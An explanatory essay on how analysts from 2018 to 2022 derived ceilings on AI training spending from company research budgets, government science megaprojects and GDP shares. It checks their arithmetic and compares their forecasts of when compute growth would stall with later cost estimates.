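# Ceilings on AI training spending drawn from research budgets and megaproject shares of GDP

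## How a spending cap becomes a date for the end of compute growth

In forecasts of AI progress, a spending cap is the most that an analyst assumes any company or government would pay to train a single AI model. Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts proposed such caps and concluded that the rapid growth in the computing used for AI would soon stall because nobody would pay for more. They based these caps on technology companies' research spending, government spending on large scientific projects, and the share of the US economy that went into the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Converting a cap into a date takes one line of arithmetic, but the inputs need more care because "the cost of training a model" can mean several very different amounts.

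### What a training run costs

A training run is one continuous computation that produces an AI model from data. Its size is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) the chips carry out. In 2018 researchers often counted compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. A frontier model is among the most compute-intensive models at its release. Price-performance is the amount of compute one dollar buys, so when it doubles, the same run costs half as much.

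Most of the money goes on hardware, which is still there when the run ends, so two cost figures for the same model can differ widely. The acquisition cost is the full price of the hardware used to train the model. The amortised cost is the share of that hardware's value that one run uses up, usually with energy added. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates the amortised cost from how quickly chips lose value as better ones appear. It estimates that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8% of what the chips were worth at the start. For GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, it puts the acquisition cost at $800 million and the amortised cost at $40 million. Neither figure includes staff or the experiments before the final run. With the experiments, the amortised hardware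 cost of GPT-4 comes to about $90 million.

In company accounts, the same server can count towards both capital expenditure and research and development expense. Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, such as data centres, which the company charges against income only as they wear out. Research and development expense is the research spending that a company charges against its income in the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, generally writes off its servers in equal parts over six years and includes some of this depreciation in research expense, according to the glossary in its *FAQs and General Information*. If it bought a $6 billion cluster and used it only for research, capital expenditure would rise by $6 billion at purchase, and research expense by $1 billion in each of the next six years. For 2025 Alphabet reported $91.4 billion of capital expenditure and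 $61.1 billion of research expense, which also covers engineers' pay and energy.

A spending cap and a training cost are comparable only if both use the same accounting basis. Amortised cost should be compared with an annual research budget, and acquisition cost with capital expenditure. Comparing the full price of a cluster with an annual research budget makes the cap look much closer than it is.

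### The trend that needed paying for

The worry about affordability started with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the compute behind well-known AI results since 2012. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network that needed two graphics cards for five to six days, and AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. That is about eighteen doublings, one every 3.4 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period.

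The post originally gave 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), a page by a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, preserves the original wording and gives the best fit as 3.43 months. The difference is trivial, but it explains why calculations from that summer start from 3.5.

The OpenAI team counted the operations directly when a paper described its model in enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. They aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. That is accurate enough to measure the trend over a 300,000-fold rise, because a threefold error at one end of the series would change the doubling time by less than a tenth.

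The caps matter because the growth in training compute after 2012 came mostly from higher spending. Between 1959 and 2012, according to data that OpenAI added later, training compute doubled about every two years. Growth at that speed costs little extra, because chips get cheaper at about the same rate. After 2012, developers used more chips. Most large results from 2012 to 2014 took one to eight graphics processors, those from 2014 to 2016 took ten to a hundred, and after that new methods let far more of them work in parallel. Cheaper computing can account for only a small part of the rise. If prices fell tenfold every four to twelve years, the range forecasters used in 2018, then cheaper computing contributed a factor of 3 to 20 over these five years. The remaining factor, between 15,000 and 110,000, was mostly growth in what developers were willing to spend on one result.

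The OpenAI team agreed that cost would eventually limit the trend in training compute, but they did not think the limit was near. They pointed out that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, while the largest training runs used hardware bought for single-digit millions of dollars. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term.

### The formula

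Two months later Ryan Carey tried to put a date on the limit, in a guest post for AI Impacts. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, needs three things: the present cost of the largest experiments, the speed at which that cost is growing, and the most that anyone would pay. The calculation is then

years left = log10(cap ÷ present cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost.

The logarithm is the number of tenfold steps between today's cost and the cap, and the second term is the time each step takes. Going from $10 million to $10 billion, for example, takes three steps. If each step takes 1.2 years, the cost reaches the cap after 3.6 years.

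Every argument from a spending cap to a date assumes that costs keep climbing at the same rate until they hit the cap and then stop. A developer who spends the same amount every year still gets more compute as chips improve, so Carey expects compute to keep growing after that, but slowly. He also treats his dates as upper bounds, since developers might lose interest well before they run out of money.

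### Carey's starting cost and growth rate

Carey uses the cost of AlphaGo Zero, about $10 million, as the present cost. That is the figure at which his two estimates meet. The first starts from a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the hardware used to train the system cost as much as $35 million and that other projects used it too. After allowing for the sharing, electricity and other running costs, Carey estimates $10–30 million. The second starts from the $6.50 an hour that Google charged to rent out its own AI chips. At that price the final run would have cost $35 million. Carey guesses that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of the public price, which gives around $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million for the whole experiment.

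The $10 million therefore includes trial runs, and the final training run is closer to $3 million. Starting from $3 million would add half an order of magnitude of growth and delay the end of compute growth by seven to nine months. The starting estimate is rough, but this has little effect on the projected date.

The growth rate of spending depends on how fast compute grows and how fast it gets cheaper. Compute was doubling every 3.5 months, so it grew tenfold (3.32 doublings) every 11.6 months, or 0.97 years. The evidence on falling prices was less settled. According to AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, the compute that a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years. More recent data on graphics processors showed slower growth. Manufacturers' specifications and launch prices implied a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, and separate benchmark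 results implied one every 12. Carey uses 4 and 12 years as the ends of his range.

The growth rate of cost is the growth rate of compute minus the rate at which prices fall, with both measured in tenfold steps per year. Compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years, or 1.03 steps a year. Prices fall tenfold every 4 years in the fast case (0.25 steps a year) and every 12 years in the slow case (0.08 steps a year). Cost therefore rises by 0.78 to 0.95 steps a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years.

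Carey's own answer is 1.13 to 1.39 years, which he rounds to 1.1 to 1.4. The difference comes from an error in a footnote. He subtracts the yearly fall in prices from 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise in compute, instead of from 1.03, the number of tenfold rises per year. Because compute grows about tenfold a year, both numbers are close to one, so correcting the error brings his dates forward by only three to six months. The error would have ruined the calculation if compute were growing more slowly.

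When compute grows tenfold a year, nearly all of the growth has to come from higher spending, so the rate at which chips get cheaper matters little. Whether computing gets ten times cheaper in four years or in twelve is a large disagreement about the hardware industry, but it changes how long costs take to rise tenfold by only about a quarter of a year.

### How much the cap matters

The end date depends on the logarithm of the spending cap, so a large error in the cap causes only a modest error in the date. Carey supposes that a company might pay up to $20 billion for one experiment and the US government up to $200 billion. On his figures, this tenfold increase in the cap extends the trend by 1.1 to 1.4 years.

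How far an error in the cap moves the date depends on how fast spending grows. Cottier and colleagues find that the amortised cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, much more slowly than Carey assumed. At that pace, costs take about 2.6 years to rise tenfold, so a tenfold error in the cap moves the date by that much. The table compares the cases, using a $10 billion cap purely as an illustration.

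| Growth in cost | Years per tenfold rise (and delay if the cap is ten times higher) | Delay if the cap is twice as high | Years from $10 million to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, as published | 1.13–1.39 | 4–5 months | 3.4–4.2 |
| Carey, with the slip corrected | 1.05–1.28 | 4–5 months | 3.2–3.8 |
| 2.4-fold a year (Cottier and colleagues) | 2.63 | 9–10 months | 7.9 |

The last column shows a further weakness, which is that an error in the growth rate stretches the whole forecast, while an error in the cap only adds or removes a fixed number of years. With the same starting cost and cap, Carey's growth rate puts the end of the trend in late 2021 or 2022, and 2.4-fold growth puts it in the middle of 2026. So in 2018 the assumption most worth doubting was that costs would keep rising so fast. Growth in compute also slowed a little. OpenAI had found tenfold growth a year, but a November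 2026 update from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at fivefold a year.

Slower growth also means that confusing acquisition cost with amortised cost causes a larger error in the date. GPT-4's acquisition cost is twenty times its amortised cost, so starting from the wrong one would move the date by about 1.5 to 1.8 years at Carey's growth rate, and by 3.4 years at 2.4-fold growth.

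A sudden fall in the price of computing would delay the date when training costs reach the cap, just as a higher cap would. Carey considers specialised chips that make compute a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement. That would allow three more tenfold increases in compute, adding three to four years, and it gives the upper end of his overall range of 3.5 to 10 years.

The formula also holds the cap fixed, although research budgets and economies grow. Correcting for this means subtracting the cap's growth rate from the cost's, with both again measured in tenfold steps per year. Alphabet's research expense rose by 24% between 2024 and 2025. If the cap grew at that rate every year, Carey's forecast would lengthen by only about an eighth, but a forecast based on 2.4-fold annual cost growth would lengthen by about a third. Carey notes that economic output would have to grow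 at least tenfold each year for the cap to keep up with the 2018 trend indefinitely.

The arithmetic doesn't determine what the cap should be, so analysts turned to three reference classes, meaning sets of past cases from which to take a typical value. Carey based his company figure on the research budgets of Amazon and Google. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used large government science projects as its standard of comparison. Carey based his estimate of the most a state might pay on the cost of two megaprojects, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, as shares of US GDP.

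## Company research budgets as the cap

A company's research budget was a natural cap on its training spending, because the record training runs of those years were research. AlphaGo Zero, for example, produced a Go program and a scientific paper, and DeepMind had no customer for either. A run that earns nothing has to be funded from the research budget, which also has to cover every other project and the researchers' pay.

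Research budgets also grow far too slowly to keep up with the 2018 trend in compute. Alphabet spent between 15.0% and 16.4% of its revenue on research in each year from 2015 to 2017 (Alphabet 2017). Its research expense rose by 35% over those two years, while compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows more than a hundredfold in the same time. Unless managers found a reason to give research a much larger share of revenue, the biggest experiments would use up the budget within a few years.

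There is also a limit to what a company will pay for a demonstration, however impressive. In a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy judged that several companies could afford training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars even if the runs produced only promising research or a little added value. Hadshar (2023) quotes the passage in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Presumably a larger run would have to cover its own cost. If so, companies would stop paying for pure research long before they exhausted their budgets.

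### Carey's private-sector calculation

Carey uses the 2017 research budgets of the two largest spenders, Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion). He rounds each to about $20 billion and supposes that the largest experiment outside government could cost that much. Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold rise, or 3.3 tenfold steps, which takes 3.7 to 4.6 years at 1.13 to 1.39 years a step. Counting from the post's publication in July 2018, private companies would be unable to keep up with the trend starting sometime between spring 2022 and early 2023. Correcting the error in his growth rate changes the range to 3.5 to 4.2 years.

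The cap was close, but compute could still grow a lot before spending reached it. Carey estimated that the largest experiment would use about 7,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero by the time it cost $20 billion, even if chips got cheaper at the slower of his two rates.

Carey's dates conflicted with what Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, had told a House committee hearing. Brockman said the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware, which Carey calls a bold prediction. At Carey's growth rates, the largest experiment would cost between $39 billion and $270 billion after five more years, two to thirteen times his cap for a company.

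Carey treats these dates as upper bounds except in one extreme scenario, where an extremely powerful AI produces massive economic gains. Those gains could justify the investment and keep the trend going for more than a decade. Ordinary revenue does not raise the cap in his calculation. A company that expected to earn $50 billion from a model would still stop at $20 billion, the size of its research budget. The dates are therefore upper bounds only if the money must come from research budgets.

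Carey gets the accounting basis right, since his $10 million and a research budget both count the cost of using hardware, not its full price. It is less clear whether these two budget lines were research budgets that a single project could have taken over.

### What the budget lines contained

Alphabet's $16.6 billion went mainly on pay, including shares granted to staff, and on facilities for researchers. The rest was depreciation and equipment. Alphabet doesn't publish the split, but it does explain why research expense rose by $2.7 billion between 2016 and 2017. Pay and facilities accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase, largely because headcount grew by 16%, and depreciation and equipment for about $0.6 billion. If depreciation and equipment made up the same share of the total as of the increase, they came to roughly $3.5 billion. That is a guess, and AI chips would have been only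 part of it.

In another respect, Alphabet's research budget understated the computing available to Google. Alphabet charges the running of its data centres, including depreciation and energy, to cost of revenues, so the computers behind its search engine and YouTube sat mostly outside the research budget. Google could have used some of them for an experiment, though they would then have been unavailable to its revenue-earning services.

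Amazon's $22.6 billion is its spending on "technology and content", because the company did not report a research budget. In Bloomberg's *Amazon Doesn't Believe in Research and Development Spending* (2018), Justin Fox wrote that he had to assume this was equivalent to research spending, as almost everyone who tracks such spending does. It covered the pay of people who developed new products, but also of people who maintained Amazon's websites and chose how to display goods on them. It also covered servers, networking equipment, and rent and utilities for data centres, including those of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies.

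The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates company reporting, had spent months asking Amazon for a proper research figure. Under American accounting rules, research includes work on new or significantly improved products but not routine changes to existing ones. Amazon (2018) replied that its staff constantly did both at once, across thousands of projects, and that it did not manage its people, projects or budgets separately for each. The regulator closed its review in March 2018 without getting the figure. The correspondence became public in April, about three months before Carey used the $22.6 billion.

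Neither company could have spent its whole research budget on a single project. Alphabet would have had no money left to pay its researchers, including those running the experiment. Amazon would have had to take servers away from paying customers and would have had nobody to maintain its website. A realistic cap based on these budgets would have been several times lower. The table shows how much earlier the trend would then end, using Carey's starting cost and published growth rates throughout.

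| Most that one experiment could cost | Where the figure comes from | Years until the trend ends |
|---|---|---|
| $22.6 billion | Amazon's whole technology and content line | 3.8–4.7 |
| $20 billion | Carey's cap | 3.7–4.6 |
| $16.6 billion | Alphabet's whole research expense | 3.6–4.5 |
| $3.5 billion | Rough guess at the equipment in Alphabet's research expense | 2.9–3.5 |
| $2 billion | A tenth of Carey's cap | 2.6–3.2 |
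| $300 million | Cotra's "few hundred million" for runs that only show research results | 1.7–2.1 |

Replacing the whole research budget with a guess at its equipment costs makes the cap nearly six times lower but brings the end of growth forward by only about a year. The accounting problems only slightly weaken Carey's dates. Most of them lower the cap, which doesn't undermine his argument because he was looking for the latest date growth could stop. The exception is the computing that Alphabet kept outside its research budget, which could have raised the cap and made the date later.

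The more serious problem is that a company can pay for computing with money outside that year's research budget. It buys clusters as capital expenditure. In 2017, Amazon spent $10.1 billion in cash on capital expenditure and acquired another $9.6 billion of property and equipment under capital leases, according to its *2018 Annual Report*. Much of this went on warehouses and on servers for Amazon's cloud customers, so, like the research budget, it was not all available for one experiment. But companies set capital expenditure by what they expect the assets to earn, and a research budget doesn't show how high that spending could go.

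### Garfinkel's comparison with drug research

A budget can also stop growing because the work it pays for yields less and less. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel accepts Carey's view that the trend would run into physical and financial limits within a decade. He thinks the more natural reading of the OpenAI data is pessimistic about progress, though many readers had taken the data as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought.

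People had already seen how much AI improved between 2012 and 2018, but OpenAI then showed that the compute behind those improvements had grown much faster than they had realised. He argues that each unit of compute had therefore achieved less than they believed, and that such fast growth was also harder to sustain. If compute was one of the main drivers of progress, he concludes, then progress should slow fairly soon, and AI should have advanced disappointingly little by then.

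Garfinkel points out that people usually draw this conclusion in other fields. In drug research, the pattern is known as Eroom's Law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Companies keep developing new drugs at a steady rate even though their research spending grows exponentially and their tools improve. He also cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that finds similar patterns in agriculture and chip manufacturing. He says that anyone who wants to treat AI differently should have clear and compelling reasons, and he thinks such reasons might exist. For example, AI might become far more useful once compute reaches some threshold, such as the amount a human brain uses, in which case fast growth would bring the threshold closer. He doubts that anyone can make every step of that argument convincing.

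The comparison is a good reason to doubt that more compute would bring proportionate progress. It is a much weaker reason to expect spending to stall, because spending on drug research kept growing exponentially, which is part of what Eroom's Law describes. Drug companies went on paying more for each new drug, presumably because a successful drug could still repay the cost. Falling output per dollar ends the growth in spending only when the output is no longer worth the money, and Garfinkel's post doesn't estimate when that would happen in AI.

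### What forecasters expected in 2022

Four years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large group about AI spending directly. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts on subjects related to existential risk. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and summarized their reasoning in a joint rationale. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the institute designed the four-stage process to reward participants both for being right and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

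Superforecasters estimated how much the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They also answered two related questions, on the price of computing and the efficiency of training, and each question had 31 or 32 respondents. Each forecaster gave a central estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true figure. For 2024 spending, the median central estimate was $35 million, and the medians for the low and high ends of the range were $10 million and $70 million.

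Their forecasts for 2050 were even further below the trend. The median forecast doubled only once every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, or grew about 9% a year, so the largest experiment of 2050 would cost roughly $300 million. At the high end of the range, with $70 million in 2024 and a doubling every 6.7 years, the largest experiment would first cost $1 billion in about 2050.

The experts as a group gave somewhat higher estimates. Their median for 2024 was $60 million, and their range for later growth was 5.7% to 19.5% a year. Very few of them worked on AI, so their estimates are weak evidence of what AI specialists thought.

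Carey projected past growth in the cost of the largest experiments forward to a cap of $20 billion, which that trend would have reached by early 2023 at the latest. Many of the superforecasters instead multiplied what the largest experiments cost at the time by a modest factor, which produced much lower forecasts. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, which is 3.5 times a starting cost of $10 million and about 1/570 of Carey's cap. Doubling every technology company's research budget would have changed Carey's answer by a few months and given these forecasters no reason to change theirs.

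One team reported that its members disagreed about future spending. The lower estimates, including the team's median, were multiples of present costs, while the higher ones were based on Cotra's expectation that spending would climb quickly towards company budgets or the share of GDP spent on past megaprojects.

The main evidence for a small multiple was that costs seemed to have stopped rising. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, in the same range as PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022. Another noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million, while the 2018 trend implied an experiment costing $0.2–1.5 billion by 2021. The same team cited Carey's post as a reason to think the trend could not have lasted much longer, since costs would have exceeded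 the whole budget of even the biggest companies by 2023 or 2024.

Those two points are hard to reconcile, because if the figures were right, spending had levelled off at about a two-thousandth of Carey's cap. Google was far from exhausting its research budget when it trained PaLM, so the budget could not have held costs down. The slowdown was evidence against the growth rate in Carey's calculation, but it did not test his cap.

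The evidence for a plateau was also thin, because it came from a handful of published models and the question covered unreleased ones too. In 2020 Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased training run was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Hadshar finds no sign that the superforecasters considered this, and notes that by 2023 estimates of actual training costs had already passed the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024.

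Some of the teams' other reasons for expecting little growth were financial. Google and Meta were cutting costs in 2022, and one team thought the days of "easy money" might be over. Another suggested that the recent spending was about status, with "researchers showing off", and that companies would soon become more sensible about it. This is the most sceptical version of the research-budget argument, because spending on prestige has no return to justify it and is easy to cut when money is short.

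Other possible limits on the cost of a training run were technical. Cheaper chips and better algorithms might offset the cost of larger models. DeepMind had recently found that the largest language models needed much more training text than developers had been giving them, and one team concluded that a shortage of text would keep models small. Developers might also build systems from separately trained parts, so total spending could rise a great deal while each run stayed cheap. Since few people thought it wise to train for more than a few months, the size of a data centre might also limit what a single run could cost.

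Some participants argued for much higher figures. They expected more money to flow into AI as it created more value, and they cited competition between rich companies and a possible national or international project. A few thought AI might speed up the economy so much that there would be no practical ceiling. The medians show that most superforecasters gave these possibilities little weight.

### The effect on timelines

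The spending forecasts matter beyond 2024 because models of AI timelines use them as inputs. Cotra's model uses comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute training a transformative AI would take, then works out when somebody could afford it. That date depends on the price of computing, improvements in algorithms and how much a developer will spend. Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, with spending then doubling every 2.5 years towards a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

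Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's model and her estimate of the compute required, but replaced the other inputs with the superforecasters' medians. This moved the median date to about 2090 and lowered the chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050 from 46% to 20%. The median ranged from about 2065 with the inputs most favourable to early AI to after 2100 with the least favourable.

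Spending growth contributed more to the delay than any other input. By 2040, spending on one run reaches about $64 billion on Cotra's path and about $130 million on the superforecasters', a gap of nearly 500-fold. Closing that gap through cheaper chips alone would take almost nine halvings in price, or some 37 years at the superforecasters' expected rate of one halving every 4.1 years. The delay would have been longer if the superforecasters hadn't been more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms. They expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, while she expected it to halve every 2 to 3.5 years.

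The result doesn't depend on Cotra's biological comparisons. Hadshar repeated the exercise with an Epoch AI model that estimates the required compute from how language models improve with scale. With Epoch's default inputs, which put spending growth at 34% to 91% a year, the median date was 2036. The superforecasters' inputs, with growth of 6.4% to 11%, moved it to 2065, and spending growth was again the most important difference.

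When asked directly after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, so neither 2065 nor 2090 was the superforecasters' own view. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35% by 2070. In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median estimate earlier, to 2040, even though she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become a little less likely after technology share prices fell.

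## The cost of government science projects as the cap

Governments have spent billions of dollars on research that nobody expected to sell, so their largest science projects are another guide to how much a single result might be worth to its funders. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used them this way in *AI and Compute*, a CSET report from January 2022. They concluded that the growth in training compute OpenAI described in 2018 could last a few more years at most, and that the slowdown might already have begun.

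### Pricing the trend

Lohn and Musser based the price of compute on what Google charged to rent its TPUs, chips designed for AI. They did not apply Carey's discount for Google's lower internal costs, because most large AI projects had relied on cloud services and they believed cloud companies earned narrow margins. A third-generation TPU running at its advertised maximum speed would take about 57 hours to complete one petaflop/s-day and would cost about $450 to rent for that time. At that rate, GPT-3, which required roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days, would have cost about $1.65 million to train.

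They then extended OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would use just over one million petaflop/s-days of compute and cost more than $450 million. Nobody had trained such a model, so the $450 million is an extrapolation, and they calculated all their later dates from it.

The price of $450 per petaflop/s-day could be too low or too high. Chips never reach their maximum speed in training, and researchers generally expect 30–50% of it at best, so the true cost could be two to three times higher. Lohn and Musser chose the low figure to avoid overstating the problem, and said that $4.6 million was probably closer to the true cost of training GPT-3. But Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) argues that the standard rental price is at least twice what a large developer pays. Google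 gave a 55% discount on a newer TPU to customers who committed to three years, and presumably still made a profit. The two errors roughly cancel, and either one alone would move the dates by only three to six months.

### The comparisons

Lohn and Musser compared the rising cost of AI training with three government projects and then with the whole US economy. The projects included the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California that studies nuclear fusion, and the search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists found in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

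| Comparison | Cost | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo programme, one year | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | About $26 trillion by 2026, at 3% growth a year | June 2026 |

The Apollo figure is several times too high because it is based on 2.2%, which Lohn and Musser gave as the programme's share of GDP but which was its share of federal outlays.

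Apollo's cost is for a single year, while the Higgs figure covers fourteen. According to IBTimes' summary of the Forbes estimate, the Higgs figure includes about $4.75 billion to build the collider, about $1 billion a year to run it from 2008, and $5 billion for experiments. The average is just under $1 billion a year, which the trend would have passed in spring 2022. A training run lasts months, so the yearly figure is arguably the fairer comparison, but using it brings the date forward by only about a year.

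All four dates assume that compute doesn't get cheaper. Lohn and Musser had some evidence for this. Amazon's cloud prices for graphics processors had stayed flat since at least 2017, and nearly all of Google's since at least 2019. At standard precision, Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020, offered only 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Newer chips trained models two to three times faster by storing numbers less precisely, but Lohn and Musser thought this technique was close to its limits.

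They also calculated that if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost of the largest model would reach US GDP in November 2026, five months later than with constant prices. Doubling every two years would delay it to May 2027. As in Carey's calculation, cheaper chips barely delay the end of a trend this fast. Even with doubling every year, the cost would pass US GDP before the end of the decade.

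### Two separate claims

Of the two claims, the dates give much stronger support to the one that a trend this fast must break. That much is certain, because nobody can spend the entire output of the United States on one model, and a cost that doubles every few months will overtake an economy that grows by 3% a year, whatever developers want.

Lohn and Musser go further, writing that even spending as much on one model as the Higgs search cost "seems improbable in the near term". They conclude from this that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, or by early 2025. Their only argument that such spending is improbable is the comparison itself.

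US GDP is about 2,000 times the cost of the Higgs search, or eleven doublings. That ratio doesn't show where between the two spending would stop. If costs doubled every 3.4 months, they would rise from the lower figure to the higher in about three years. If they doubled every ten months, the rise would take about nine years, and the forecast would depend heavily on whether the science projects were the right comparison.

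### Models that were already behind

The CSET report itself contained evidence that the trend had slowed. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the largest model would have used about 20,000 petaflop/s-days of compute if the trend had held. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of that, which put it about eight months behind the trend.

The main larger models since then were Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG's developers didn't say how long they had trained it, so Lohn and Musser used the developers' earlier estimate for a one-trillion-parameter model, which was 42,000 petaflop/s-days, or $19.2 million at Google's prices. Even that hypothetical model, almost twice the size of the real one, would have been a year behind the trend in October 2021. The $450 million starting cost was more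 than twenty times that $19.2 million.

Epoch AI criticised the starting cost on these grounds and was 70% confident that the most expensive training run of 2021 had cost less than $45 million. Lohn and Musser replied by email that they had meant the figure to show that the growth was unsustainable, which hardly depends on the starting cost, and not to estimate actual spending. This is a good defence of the claim that the trend must break, but not of the dates for the National Ignition Facility and the Higgs search, which were less than a year and a half away and needed a realistic starting cost.

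The growth rate was a larger problem. OpenAI had fitted its trend to about 15 models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), published a month after the CSET report, used data on more than 120. It found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, but only about every ten months in a separate group of very large models that began around 2015. The boundaries of that group are debatable, but the ten-month figure changed little when the researchers varied them.

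The table below repeats the CSET calculation with these slower rates, starting from the $19.2 million model. It holds the price of compute constant and assumes GDP grows 3% a year.

| Starting cost | Doubling time | National Ignition Facility | Higgs search | US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million, end of 2021 (Lohn and Musser) | 3.4 months | October 2022 | May 2023 | June 2026 |
| $19.2 million, October 2021 | 3.4 months | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2027 |
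| $19.2 million, October 2021 | 6 months | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | Early 2032 |
| $19.2 million, October 2021 | 10 months | Early 2028 | 2029 | 2039 |

The more realistic starting cost adds about a year to each date. The slower growth rates then delay the GDP crossing by another five to twelve years. Other analysts who redid the extrapolation got similar results. Epoch AI moved the crossing date from 2027 to 2032, or to 2043 if costs grew only as fast as they had for the largest models. Fortune (2024) reported that Lennart Heim, who helped build Epoch AI's dataset, expected the hardware cost of one model to pass US GDP around the mid-2030s if the trend continued.

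In a 2022 projection of compute trends, Epoch AI agreed with Carey and with Lohn and Musser that spending can't outgrow the economy by a wide margin for many years. It repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling time and found that the trend could last roughly another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly computing got cheaper. It gave the 8-year estimate a weight of 75%.

The GDP comparison also influenced later forecasts. Epoch AI first estimated that training costs would grow about 2.5-fold a year, then cut this to about twofold, partly because Lohn and Musser had argued that spending on the scale of US GDP was implausible. The first estimate was very close to the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues measured a year later.

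### What a collider shows about a product

A particle collider has no customers, so European governments paid for most of the Large Hadron Collider, and how much they paid depended on how they valued physics against other uses of the money. Politicians can also cancel a project after construction has started. According to Metanexus' *Why “Big Science” Is Worth the Cost*, the US Congress did this in 1993 to the Superconducting Super Collider, a still larger machine being built in Texas.

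The Higgs search also cost far less than governments could afford. According to IBTimes, fourteen years of it cost less than one year of NASA's budget. Some twenty countries chose to spend the $13.25 billion on one question in physics, and there is no obvious reason why that amount should limit spending on anything else.

The amount worth spending on a product depends on what buyers will pay. If a company expects a model to bring in $20 billion more than it costs to run, a $13 billion training run can make sense. The company may be wrong about its sales, and investors may refuse to take the risk, but the cost of a particle collider doesn't help judge either possibility. Government science projects are a suitable comparison for models that only demonstrate a result, as AlphaGo Zero did, and would be for a government AI project with no commercial aim.

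By January 2022, language models were becoming products. Lohn and Musser mention Codex, a version of GPT-3 that writes computer code, as one of the "financially viable products" that OpenAI was developing. They suggest this might explain why GPT-4 was taking so long, and they expected developers to keep shifting from training huge models to adapting existing ones. But income from such products could also pay for the next huge model. Lohn and Musser note that adapting a general model takes far less computing than training it. If one expensive training run can support many products, it is worth more to the company that pays for it.

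Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, later used OpenAI's published results to relate a model's training cost to its success on a set of programming problems. A $10 million model would solve about 64% of them, a $100 million model 74%, a $1 billion model about 80%, and a $1 trillion model just over 91%. Larger models also cost more to run, by his estimate about ten times as much when the training budget rises a hundredfold. He considered these diminishing returns a likely reason for the slower growth in compute that he saw in the data by then.

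Percentage scores may make the returns look worse than they are. A score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten as it nears that limit, and a fixed set of problems can't measure how a better model does on harder ones. Lohn allows that small improvements in performance might be valuable enough to justify the rising cost. Asking whether they are doesn't settle how much anyone would spend, but it is more useful than asking what a collider cost, because the answer depends on what a model can do.

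### Chips and coordination

*AI and Compute* considered three limits, including cost and the supply of chips. Lohn and Musser estimated from shipment figures that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and they assumed that each lasted three years. By December 2025, the trend would require a model that used all of those chips for their entire working lives. The chip estimate is rough and probably too high, but even ten times as many chips would delay the date by only a year.

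Like the GDP crossing, this proves that a 3.4-month trend can't continue. It is weaker evidence against slower growth, because manufacturers build more factories when customers pay for more chips. A later Epoch AI analysis treats supply mainly as a source of delay. An AI company that spends $30 million to $1 billion on chips waits about half a year for them, while a very large data centre with its own power plant, costing $10–30 billion, takes two to three years.

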